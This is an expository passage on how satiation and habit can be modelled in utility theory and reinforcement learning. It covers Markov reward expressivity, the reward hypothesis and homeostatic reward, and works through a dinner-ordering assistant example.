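The negative numbers come from the choice of curve. The quadratic v for pizza peaks at z = 1.25 and then falls, so too much pizza makes her worse off. With a curve that never falls, such as the square root, a satiated person would enjoy pizza less but never dislike it. The linear form also has no lower limit. If ρ were 0.9, daily pizza would eventually be worth 3 − 36 = −33 on the same scale, which is hard to believe, so the form is better suited to moderate levels of satiation.

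### Satiation together with habit

The dinner example leaves out habit formation. Baucells and Sarin include it in a second model by adding a habituation level r, the amount that the person is used to consuming. Consuming x now gives her

v(y + x − r) − v(y).

If she consumes exactly what she is used to, she gets zero utility. The habituation level r moves towards her recent consumption x at speed α, so next period's r is αx + (1 − α)r. The satiation level y now grows only with consumption above the habituation level, so next period's y is ρ(y + x − r). The combined model reduces to the satiation model when α = 0 and there is no initial habit, and to a model of habit alone when ρ = 0 and there is no initial satiation. If satiation grew with all consumption instead, the combined model would no longer satisfy local substitution.

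To compare the models, Baucells and Sarin consider someone who starts with no satiation or habit and consumes one unit in the first period. They set α and ρ to 0.5 in the models that use them, and ask how much utility she gets from consuming zero, one or two units in the second period. The table uses the curve from their other numerical examples, √z for positive z and −2.25√|z| for negative z, so losses count for more than equal gains.

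| Model | Nothing | One unit | Two units | Gain from the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Habit only | −1.59 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Satiation only | 0 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Habit and satiation | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 |

One unit is less enjoyable in each of the other models than under discounted utility, but the last column, which Baucells and Sarin call willingness to pay, shows that the reasons differ. A satiated person would give up only 0.52 to have the unit. A person with a habit would give up 2.30, because going without would be unpleasant. In the combined model the two effects cancel here, because willingness to pay depends only on y − r. An observer who saw only the willingness to pay of a person in this model would conclude that her past consumption had not affected her, although she enjoys the unit less than a third as much as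 before.

If someone consumes one unit in every period, her willingness to pay falls steadily in the satiation model and rises in the habit model. In the combined model, it can fall first and rise later. Baucells and Sarin suggest that opera and spicy food follow this pattern, with beginners willing to pay less than people who are used to them. They expect habit to matter little for shelter, sleep, company and food in general, so leaving it out of the dinner example is reasonable.

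The combined model also allows for craving. When someone consumes less than she is used to, her satiation level can drop below zero, so the next helping starts on the steep part of the curve. For example, with y = −1 and r = 0, one unit is worth 2.25 instead of 1. A long pause can therefore raise her enjoyment above its original level, whereas in the satiation model it only restores that level.

Baucells and Sarin use this model to find the plan with the highest utility in any single period. Suppose someone has 100 units to consume over several periods, with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. If she saves everything for the last period, her utility in that period is 10. If she instead consumes 26 units five periods before the end, nothing for the next four periods, and the remaining 74 units in the last, her utility in the last period is 12. But the periods without consumption are unpleasant, so this plan's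 total utility is about 6.4, compared with 10 for saving everything. Baucells and Sarin warn that maximizing peak utility may not be a rational way to plan.

Habit also affects how much variety is best. In another of their examples, a person chooses one of three equally attractive goods in each period, with ρ = 0.2. When α is 0.01 or less, she should rotate all three. When α is 0.05, she should alternate between any two, because taking up the third would create another habit to maintain. When α is 0.1 or more, she should stay with one good. People with identical tastes could therefore end up with different favourites because of an arbitrary first choice. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, the published version of this work, presents the trade-off between variety and acquired habits as a unique feature of the model.

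### The best plan when amounts can vary

If the woman can choose how much to consume as well as which dish to eat, satiation affects how she should spread a fixed budget over time. In the discounted utility model with a concave v and no discounting, the best plan is to consume equal amounts in every period. In the satiation model, the best plan is U-shaped, with more consumption in the first and last periods and a constant, smaller amount in between.

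For example, suppose she has a budget of 100 units over five days, with ρ = 0.5 and the square-root curve. The best plan is to eat about 20 units on the first day, 10 on each of the next three, and 49 on the last. She can eat more on the first day than on the middle days because she starts with no satiation. On the three middle days she eats just enough to replace the satiation that faded overnight. She eats the most on the last day because there is no later meal to spoil. This plan gives a total utility of 13.0, slightly more than the 12.7 she would get from eating equal amounts each day.

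*Satiation and Satisfaction*, an article from Baucells's business school, Darden, uses this high-low-high pattern to explain why concerts open strongly and save the best for last. A related model of fatigue, in *It Is Time to Get Some Rest*, gives a similar pattern for effort. But the large last helping depends on there being a last period, so only the steady middle of the plan is relevant to an assistant that orders dinner indefinitely.

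When the model includes both satiation and habit, the best amounts rise over time under fairly general conditions, with the possible exception of the first period, because large early amounts would raise the level she is used to. In an example from Baucells and Sarin, someone divides 100 units between two equally attractive goods over ten periods, with only one good in each period. The best plan alternates between the goods while the amounts grow from 3.8 to 19.3.

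### Finding the parameters

Nobody can observe a satiation level directly. To use the model for a particular person, we need a way to check that it describes her preferences and to measure ρ, λ and her initial satiation level.

Axioms turn a model into claims about preferences that could prove false. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models* proposes one called shifted difference independence. Suppose that in the satiation model, half of a person's satiation carries over to the next day (ρ = 0.5), so a pizza eaten yesterday has the same effect as half a pizza already eaten tonight. If she had a pizza yesterday, going from half a pizza to one and a half tonight should be worth as much to her as going from one pizza to two when she has had none lately. Both changes take her satiation level from 1 to 2. We could test this by asking how much she would pay for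 each change.

In *Everything in Moderation*, Manel Baucells and Lin Zhao develop a different set of axioms, which specify the preferences the satiation model can represent. Unlike discounted utility, these preferences include what Baucells and Zhao call a de-satiation motive, a reason to hold back so that satiation can fade. For example, Darden recommends two three-day kayaking holidays over one of six days.

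Baucells and Zhao also show, as a proof of concept, how to measure all the model's parameters from consumption rates. These include the decay rate and the initial satiation level, which they say nobody had known how to measure.

In the linear form, ratings alone cannot determine b and λ if the initial satiation level is unknown. Suppose the woman rates pizza 3, 1 and 0 on three successive evenings. Her enjoyment fell by 2 and then by 1, and the ratio of successive falls is ρ, so ρ = 0.5. If she had eaten no pizza lately before the first evening, then b = 3 and λ = 4, as in the running example. But someone with b = 5 and λ = 6 would give the same ratings if she began with a satiation level of 1/3, perhaps because she had ordered pizza for herself the previous week. More evenings of pizza would not distinguish the two, since their ratings would remain identical.

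A long pause would distinguish the two women, because afterwards one would rate pizza 3 and the other 5. If the assistant wrongly assumed when planning meals that the second woman had started fresh, it would expect pizza every other day to be worth 1.67 to her each time, when it would be worth 3. The assistant therefore has another reason to sometimes leave a gap between repeats of a dish, even when she has not asked for one.

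Puig bases his axioms on money, which does not satiate in his model. For each dish and each history of past meals, there is a unique payment that would be just enough to persuade a diner to give the dish up. Tracking this payment as her history changes separates the effect of satiation from the effect of discounting, so each can have its own axioms. An economist could then replace exponential discounting with a stronger preference for the present without changing the satiation axioms.

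Puig also objects that earlier models, including Baucells and Sarin's, tie the rate of satiation to the rate of recovery. Someone might tire of oysters quickly and take a long time to want them again, but tire of chocolate slowly and soon want more. Puig's model multiplies a dish's value by one number each time a person eats it. When she eats something else, the value recovers at a separate rate until it reaches its original level.

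The objection is partly right. In the linear form, λ can make the fall in enjoyment as large as we like without changing ρ. But ρ determines both how quickly enjoyment levels off under daily consumption and how quickly it returns during a pause. So the model can't describe a dish for which her enjoyment stops falling within two days but takes a month to return. Baucells and Sarin acknowledge that satiation might build up faster than it fades, which would require a separate retention factor for each process.

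Puig adds that models like theirs were designed to explain how much people consume and are poorly suited to choices between products or restaurants. But Baucells and Sarin apply their model to such choices, including one between Indian and American food for dinner. Puig's basic model can never make a liked dish unpleasant, because it multiplies the dish's value by a number between 0 and 1. He needs an extension to allow for that, whereas the linear form allows it without one.

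## When can a reward function represent a preference that satiates?

A Markov reward can represent satiation if the state records enough of what a person has recently consumed. If the state records too little, no choice of reward values will work, and a theorem about which preferences Markov rewards can represent shows why.

The theorem grew out of a debate about the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which this is true.

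They start from a person's preferences between histories and ask whether some reward function would rank the histories in the same order. A history is a finite sequence of steps. In the dinner example, each step is one dinner, so "pizza, then salad" is a history of two steps. The person must also rank lotteries over histories, such as a coin flip between two different weeks of dinners, because her choices between guaranteed histories don't show how much more she likes one than another.

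### The five axioms

The first four conditions are the axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded expected utility theory. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that her preference between A and B stay the same when both are mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is as good to her as B.

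A person satisfies these axioms exactly when we can give each history a utility u such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Someone who satiates can satisfy all four, and so be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Suppose the woman with the dinner assistant ranks lotteries by the total enjoyment she expects, without discounting. If she starts unsatiated, the first pizza is worth 3 and a second one the next day is worth 1, so u(pizza, pizza) = 4. Pizza followed by salad is worth 3 + 2 = 5.

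Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different histories. Let t·A stand for history A with the step t placed in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that each step t have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

The original version does not use utilities and instead requires indifference between two lotteries. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise.

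Placing t in front may shrink the difference between A and B, but it must shrink every difference in the same proportion and cannot reverse any of them. γ(t) works like a discount factor, except that it can vary from step to step, while δ is the same at every step.

The Markov reward theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r(t) and discounts γ(t) for which

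u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is any history and the empty history has utility 0. The main step of the proof is short. If B is the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and we can define r(t) as u(t). In the other direction, writing the formula once for A and once for B and subtracting gives back the axiom. When γ(t) equals δ for every step, the formula is the ordinary discounted sum of rewards.

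### Testing satiation against the fifth axiom

The first case is γ(pizza) = 1, which means no discounting. The axiom then requires that the woman not care which of two histories an extra pizza precedes. Suppose she chooses between two coin flips. The first gives her either "pizza, pizza" or a single salad. The second gives her either "pizza, salad" or a single pizza. Each flip's two outcomes contain two pizzas and one salad in total, but the first flip is worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 to her and the second (5 + 3)/2 = 4. She prefers the second because it never gives her pizza two nights in a row.

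No other value of γ(pizza) works either. She prefers pizza to salad by 1 when she has had no pizza lately, but prefers salad to pizza by 1 the night after a pizza. To satisfy the axiom, γ(pizza) would have to be −1, and negative values are not allowed. Allowing them wouldn't help, because a value of −1 would also reverse all her other preferences. For example, she would have to prefer soup to salad after eating pizza, but she still prefers salad by 1.

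Satiation also fails the test when it is too mild to reverse any preference. Suppose each dish loses value equal to its satiation level, instead of 4 times that level. The night after a pizza, another pizza is then worth 2.5, still more than a salad. The table gives the value of γ(pizza) that each pair of dishes would require.

| Pair | Difference when fresh | After pizza, loss factor 4 | Required γ(pizza) | After pizza, loss factor 1 | Required γ(pizza) |
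|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza over salad | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Salad over soup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza over soup | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

With the milder loss factor, all three required values are between 0 and 1, but they differ, and a step can have only one value. The axiom fails because eating the pizza reduces her enjoyment of pizza but not of salad or soup. Discounting the future would multiply every value in the table by δ, so the conflict would remain.

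Choices between lotteries can reveal the conflict even when choices between dishes do not. Suppose she can have a salad for certain, or a 60% chance of pizza and a 40% chance of soup. If she did not have pizza the night before, the gamble is worth 2.2 to her and the salad 2, so she takes the gamble. If she did, the gamble is worth only 1.9, so she takes the salad.

Mild satiation also changes which plan is best. If she ate pizza every day, her enjoyment would fall from 3 towards 2 but never reach it, so she would not prefer a fresh salad on any evening. But if she alternated the two, her enjoyment would average 2.17 in the long run, compared with 2 for pizza every day. An assistant that ordered salad only once she preferred it would always order pizza, which would leave her worse off than alternating.

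A heavy lunch makes every dish less appealing at dinner. A discount γ(t) that varies by step misrepresents this fullness because it multiplies the value of the whole remaining history. Lowering it to make tonight's dinner less valuable would reduce the value of next month's dinners by the same proportion.

### Memorylessness and additivity

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had already separated two conditions that the fifth axiom combines. One of them, memorylessness, requires that a person's ranking of future plans not depend on how she reached the present state. Together with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it guarantees that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier, which scales all later rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if γ(t) may also exceed 1. Shakerinava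 and Ravanbakhsh compare memorylessness to Koopmans's stationarity, which the woman also violates.

A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger condition called additivity. Suppose two lotteries each have a branch with the same probability, and both branches begin with the same past. Additivity requires that a person's preference between the lotteries stay the same if we replace that past with another one in both branches. Unlike memorylessness, additivity allows the lotteries' other branches to differ, so it also restricts how strongly she prefers one future to another.

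Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find additivity hard to interpret directly and suggest judging it by what it implies. If some parts of a plan are fixed and others are still open, a person with additive preferences can choose the best option for each open part without considering the other parts. In the running example, pizza is the best single dinner, so additivity would make "pizza, pizza" the best pair of dinners for Monday and Tuesday. But that pair is worth 4, while "pizza, salad" is worth 5. An assistant that optimizes each evening separately is applying additivity, even if its designer doesn't know the concept.

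### Behaviour that no Markov reward can single out

The theorem is about preferences, but a designer may only want the assistant to behave in a certain way, for example by varying the menu. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no Markov reward produces the desired behaviour. One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward gives all four policies that do this a higher value than every other policy.

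Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. To turn it into a dinner problem, let the two states be odd and even days. The woman wants pizza on one and salad on the other, and doesn't mind which way round. The four possible plans have these rewards over two days:

- pizza then salad: R(odd, pizza) + R(even, salad)
- salad then pizza: R(odd, salad) + R(even, pizza)
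- pizza twice: R(odd, pizza) + R(even, pizza)
- salad twice: R(odd, salad) + R(even, salad)

The two varied plans together contain the same four numbers as the two repetitive plans, so the varied plans cannot both score higher than both repetitive ones, whatever the numbers are. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, because the value of tonight's dish depends on which dish came before.

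Abel and colleagues also give an efficient linear-programming algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They conclude that inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived cases. But people's goals are not random sets of policies, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often real preferences would lack a suitable reward. Preferences that satiate support their conclusion better, because they are common and we can identify why a reward fails to express them.

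Randomizing does not solve the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that under any Markov reward, a policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. No such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Similarly, if an assistant without memory earns the maximum reward by choosing pizza or salad at random with equal probability, it also earns the maximum by ordering pizza every night.

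A designer who wants a particular rota can get it if the state includes the day. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for following a chosen rule and −1 for departing from it makes any deterministic rule of this kind optimal. The assistant would then order pizza on Mondays and salad on Tuesdays. But this reward describes the rota without measuring her enjoyment. If the pizzeria closed one Monday, pizza would still score −1 on Tuesday, even though she would enjoy it more than anything else on the menu that day.

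### Putting the past into the state

If a reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that one exists. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for taking step t after history h as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

For a second pizza in a row, this is 4 − 3 = 1, which is the utility she gets from it. The rewards always add up to the utility of the whole history because the terms in between cancel.

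Computing this reward requires complete memory, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited resources may be unable to do it. The reward is also hard to learn. With three dishes, there are 3¹⁴, or almost 4.8 million, possible sequences of dinners over a fortnight, and an assistant that treated the sequences as unrelated would need a separate estimate for each. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on general histories are a reasonable target for learning.

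Adding the satiation level y of each dish to the state avoids both problems. The reward for pizza is then 3 − 4y, which is Markov, and the rewards sum to her total enjoyment. Memorylessness also holds again, because Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh require only that plans starting from the same state keep their ranking, and "no pizza lately" and "pizza last night" are now different states. They recommend this kind of repair for goals that depend on the past.

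Preferences other than satiation can also require the state to include past events. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer penalizes variation in the total reward heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires a record of the first reward. Adding that record to the state solves the problem, just as adding last night's dinner does for satiation.

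A designer can also use a rougher summary than y. The table shows what the assistant could achieve in the long run with different amounts of memory.

| What the assistant remembers | What it orders | Average enjoyment per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pizza every day | −1 |
| Nothing | Dishes at random (46% pizza, 33% salad, 21% soup) | 0.79 |
| The last dinner | Pizza, salad, soup in turn | 1.43 |
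| The last two dinners | Pizza, salad, pizza, soup in turn | 1.45 |

In this example, the assistant can choose dinners almost as well by remembering only the last dinner as by remembering the last two. But the last dinner alone isn't enough to represent her enjoyment. Pizza after soup is worth 2.43 if the assistant keeps to the rotation, but at most 2 if she also had pizza the night before the soup. The assistant's value for pizza after soup would therefore be right only as long as it kept ordering in the same way.

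*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives designers a way to identify the right summary of the past by deriving it from the preferences themselves. Haskell treats two pasts as equivalent if the external situation is now the same, if every plan for the future is equally good after either of them, and if they stay equivalent when the same next step follows both. He proves that, for a finite number of periods and under certain axioms, merging equivalent pasts gives the smallest summary that still allows step-by-step evaluation.

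Suppose the woman ate either half a pizza last night or a whole one the night before. Her pizza satiation level tonight is 0.25 in both cases, so the two pasts are equivalent in the model and the state needs only y. If she also formed habits, the two pasts might leave her used to different amounts of pizza. They would then count as different under Haskell's test, and the state would also need a habituation level.

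If she always eats one whole dish a night, the test merges no two pasts in the running example. With ρ = 0.5, the binary digits of the satiation level show which nights she had pizza. A level of 0.101, for instance, means that she had pizza yesterday and three days ago. The exact level therefore contains as much information as the full log. Storing the level is still better, because its later digits hardly matter. Everything she ate more than a week ago changes tonight's enjoyment by about 0.03 at most, so the assistant can round the level off.

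Someone must also be able to observe the right summary. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to come from a designer who sees more than the agent does. The woman could rate each dinner, and the sum of her ratings would match her preferences even if the assistant knew nothing about satiation. But the assistant would then see pizza earn 3 on one evening and 1 on another for no visible reason, so it could not plan tomorrow's order. To plan, it needs to compute y from its own log, which it can do if it knows ρ and she doesn't eat a calzone elsewhere. Even a complete log of meals would not show what she has just been remembering, which also affects her enjoyment.

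### Scoring the whole plan at once

A designer can score a whole plan of dinners directly, instead of scoring each dinner and adding up the scores. For example, the plan's score can be a concave function of how often it includes each dish.

The random menu in the table comes from such a function. If the assistant orders pizza with probability q each night, her pizza satiation level averages q, because ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1 when ρ = 0.5. Pizza is then worth 3 − 4q on average, and it contributes q(3 − 4q) to her average day. Salad and soup contribute in the same way, with 2 and 1 in place of 3. The sum is concave in the three probabilities and reaches its maximum of 0.79 at the proportions in the table. (Researchers usually call such problems convex reinforcement learning, because minimizing a convex function is the same as maximizing a concave one.)

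No fixed set of rewards for the three dishes could replace this score. At the best mix, each dish has the same marginal value, about −0.67. If the designer used these marginal values as rewards, every mix would get the same score, including pizza every night. The concave score has a single best mix because the marginal values change as the mix changes.

But this score ignores the order of the dinners. Pizza and salad on alternate days average 1.17, while a year of pizza followed by a year of salad averages about −1.5, even though the frequencies are the same. A function of frequencies alone would be accurate for every order only if satiation never faded, since then only the number of servings would matter.

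Submodular functions can take the order into account. A function is submodular if adding a new item to a set never raises the function's value by more than adding it to a subset of that set. Here the items are dated meals, such as "pizza on Wednesday". In the running example, two pizzas n days apart reduce her total enjoyment by 4 × 0.5ⁿ. A Wednesday pizza therefore adds 3 to a plan with no other pizza, 2 if there is one on Monday, and 1 if there are pizzas on both Monday and Friday. Having more pizzas in the plan can only lower the amount that another pizza adds, so her total enjoyment is a submodular function of the dated meals.

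The submodular score gives every plan the same total as the augmented state does, so it describes the same preference. It is less convenient, though, because it scores only the whole plan. Markov rewards give a value for each step, which an agent needs for dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by working backwards one step at a time. The assistant can recover these step values by keeping track of y.

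Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list several other ways of stating goals that they judge more expressive than Markov rewards, including temporal logic, constraints on expected totals, and short programs that produce rewards. A designer could use temporal logic to write a rule like "no pizza within two days of the last one", but the agent would still have to remember the last pizza, so its state grows here too. A constraint such as "pizza on at most half of all days" would force some variety but, like the concave score, would not control the spacing. Bowling and colleagues also show that constraints on expected totals can violate independence and continuity, though satiation itself violates neither.

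Using several rewards instead of one doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom and allows rewards ranked by priority, so that the second counts only when the first is tied. Its discounted version still requires temporal γ-indifference. If the designer ranked health first and enjoyment second, the enjoyment reward would misrepresent the value of the second pizza just as a single reward does.

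*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) takes another approach, adding a running quantity called a stock to the state. Abel and Ho explain that this makes it possible to state goals such as keeping a total within a range. The satiation level is a similar quantity, although it rises with meals and fades between them.

### Does the reward hypothesis survive?

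Satiation can be used to argue for or against the reward hypothesis. A defender can point out that Sutton's statement refers to a reward signal without mentioning any particular state. A reward that depends on y is still a reward, and an agent that maximizes its sum will serve the woman well. The counterexamples would then show only that someone chose the wrong state. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and colleagues, in follow-up work from 2022, resolved their own two-state example with a simple way of constructing states.

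A critic can reply that this defence weakens the hypothesis. If we may add anything we like to the state, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already guarantee that a suitable reward exists, and the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that people's goals satisfy those axioms. Whoever decides what the state records has then already described most of the goal.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) partly support the critic in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They call the reward hypothesis a dogma, though they grant that the word hardly fits, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it has led to much successful research. They want designers who write down a Markov reward to know that this forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, and to consider other ways of describing goals. But their examples concern other axioms. Someone may be unable to rank happiness against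 justice, which violates completeness, and attitudes to risk can violate independence. Enlarging the state would not supply a missing ranking, so incomparable values are a harder case for the hypothesis than satiation.

The defence seems right that a reward function can represent satiation. In the running example, adding three numbers to the state is enough, and the assistant can compute them from its own orders. But the critic seems right that in practice designers often take the state as given and look for a reward to fit it. Abel and Ho suggest a reason for this habit, arguing that the field has in effect chosen its assumptions about how rewards combine because they make values easy to compute. They leave open which axioms a goal ought to satisfy.

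The choice of state matters even more when a program estimates the reward from someone's behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh caution that a reward function may not capture a person's preferences unless those preferences are additive. The woman's preferences are additive if the state includes her satiation levels, but not if it includes only the fact that it is dinner time.

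## Can a reward be built from needs that fill up?

A reward that depends on satiation levels can describe how the woman's enjoyment of pizza falls, but it doesn't explain why. Part of the explanation is that food and drink meet bodily needs, and those needs can be filled. The body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process biologists call homeostasis. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) derive reward from this process. In their theory, a drink is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state.

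The theory builds on drive-reduction theory, which the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943. Hull's theory lost support when it failed to explain several findings about animals. Keramati and Gutkin add reinforcement learning, so their agent can learn which actions will meet its needs later.

### From a need to a reward

The internal state H lists the current levels of the quantities that the body regulates, and the set point H* lists their ideal levels. The drive D(H) is the distance between the two:

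D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ might be the amount of water in the body and h₂ its blood sugar. The parameters n and m determine how steeply the drive rises with distance. An intake K, such as a drink, moves the internal state from H to H + K, and the reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an agent regulates only water. With n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is the square of the distance between its water level and the set point. It starts 5 units short and then takes three drinks of 3 units each.

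| Drink | Water before | Water after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 short | 2 short | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| Second | 2 short | 1 over | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 over | 4 over | 1 | 16 | −15 |

The same drink gives a large reward at first, then a small one, then a negative one. The reward is still Markov as long as the state includes H.

One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the agent is 5 units short of both food and water, the first drink is worth only about 10, because most of the remaining drive comes from hunger. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Their formula also makes the agent cautious. When it is 5 units short of water alone, a guaranteed drink of 2 units is worth 16, while a coin flip between 4 units and nothing is worth 12 on average.

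Earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the animal's level of deprivation, so a larger drink was always better for a thirsty animal. In the homeostatic model, a drink of 6 units is worth −12 to an agent that is 2 units short, because the drink leaves the agent 4 units over. An experimenter could therefore compare the models by offering oversized portions.

Baucells and Sarin's satiation model has the same form, because a meal's value is again the difference between two points on a curve. Suppose the woman's drive for pizza is 2(1.25 − y)², where y is her pizza satiation level. Her first pizza lowers the drive from 3.125 to 0.125, so it is worth 3. A second pizza the next evening lowers it from 1.125 to 0.125, so it is worth 1. Both values match the running example, and the set point of 1.25 is where her enjoyment curve peaks.

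But for Baucells and Sarin, satiation fades during the night between the pizzas without a penalty. In a homeostatic reward, her returning appetite raises the drive from 0.125 to 1.125, which counts as −1. So her homeostatic rewards add up to 3, although her enjoyment of the two pizzas totals 4.

### Does it pay to get hungry?

Without discounting, a sum of homeostatic rewards telescopes, which means that all the terms in between cancel:

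(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{w−1} − D_w) = D₀ − D_w

Only the starting drive D₀ and the final drive D_w remain. The three drinks earn 21 + 3 − 15 = 9, which is 25 − 16. Since a drive can't be negative, no agent can earn more than its starting drive, however long it lives.

This cap makes the homeostatic total a poor measure of how much someone enjoys life. If each dish in the running example had its own drive, the starting drives would be 3.125 for pizza, 2 for salad and 1.125 for soup. The total reward from a lifetime of dinners could be at most 6.25, the sum of these drives, even though rotating the three dishes gives the woman an average enjoyment of 1.43 a day.

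An undiscounted total also ignores what happens along the way. An agent could spend a week in severe thirst, drink just before the end and score as well as one that was never thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting removes this problem. For a path that ends at the set point, the discounted rewards rearrange to

(D₀ − D₁) + δ(D₁ − D₂) + δ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − δ)(D₁ + δD₂ + δ²D₃ + …)

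The last bracket is the discounted sum of the agent's drives. Because D₀ is fixed from the start and 1 − δ is positive whenever δ is below 1, the path with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum. In this sense, seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same goal.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that discounting is necessary for stability and offer this as a reason why animals discount. But the conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. A designer could instead penalize the agent at every step by the size of its current drive, and then even an undiscounted sum would favour a stable body. The proof shows why an agent with their reward should discount, but it is weaker evidence about why animals do.

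The same algebra shows that an agent gains nothing by making itself thirsty in order to enjoy drinking more. Suppose it starts at the set point, lets itself become 3 units short of water and then drinks 3 units. Its reward is −9 for getting thirsty and +9 for drinking. Without discounting, these cancel. With δ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.9 overall, because the positive reward comes later and is discounted.

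For the same reason, Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal facing both a gain and a loss will take the gain first. If an agent is 3 units short of water, drinking 3 units and then losing 3 is worth 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. Losing 3 units and then drinking 3 is worth −27 + 24.3 = −2.7, although the agent ends up with the same amount of water.

This result holds only if the reward counts the growth of a need as well as its relief. If a designer rewarded only drinking, the agent would earn 8.1 each time it made itself thirsty and then drank, so it would have a reason to repeat the cycle.

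An agent may still gain by raising its drive to prevent a larger disturbance. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had apparently learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory could not explain why an animal would move away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to warm up early because doing so raises its drive less than the drop would.

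### Evidence from animals

A 1969 experiment separated the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. They were soon pecking it often, and they stopped as their thirst faded. For others, it delivered the same amount of water to the stomach, and they showed no interest in it.

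If reward were simply the fall in thirst, both groups should have learned to use the yellow key. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates K from taste and other sensations in the mouth, because digestion is too slow to show how much a drink helped. Water that bypasses the mouth therefore brings no reward, though it still reduces thirst. In the experiments, the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped, whether or not it passed through the mouth. The proposal would also explain why animals want saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories, but it weakens the link between reward and stability, because the proof now requires the estimates to be right on average.

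Research on dopamine offers some support. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger, increases the activity of these neurons, while leptin and insulin reduce it. The neurons also respond to unexpected food before the food could have met any bodily need. Both findings fit a reward that depends on the animal's internal state and on an early estimate of how the food will change that state.

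Most of this evidence predates the theory, and Keramati and Gutkin could choose the parameters in the simulations. The simulations show that one formula can produce several known patterns of behaviour. New experiments on oversized portions, or on whether animals take gains before losses, would test the theory more rigorously.

### Pleasures without a known set point

People and animals also eat when they don't need food. To allow for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food, regardless of the agent's drive. If drive is the squared distance from the set point and each serving contains K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, if K is 3 and T is 6, the agent behaves as if its set point were 1 unit higher. In their simulations, agents with access to such food ate more and settled above their real set point.

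Keramati and Gutkin use the bonus to explain overeating, but it can also make it worthwhile for the agent to make itself hungry. Since every serving now adds T, the total reward no longer has a cap. The agent that makes itself 3 units short and then refills would now gain −9 + 0.9 × (9 + 6) = 4.5.

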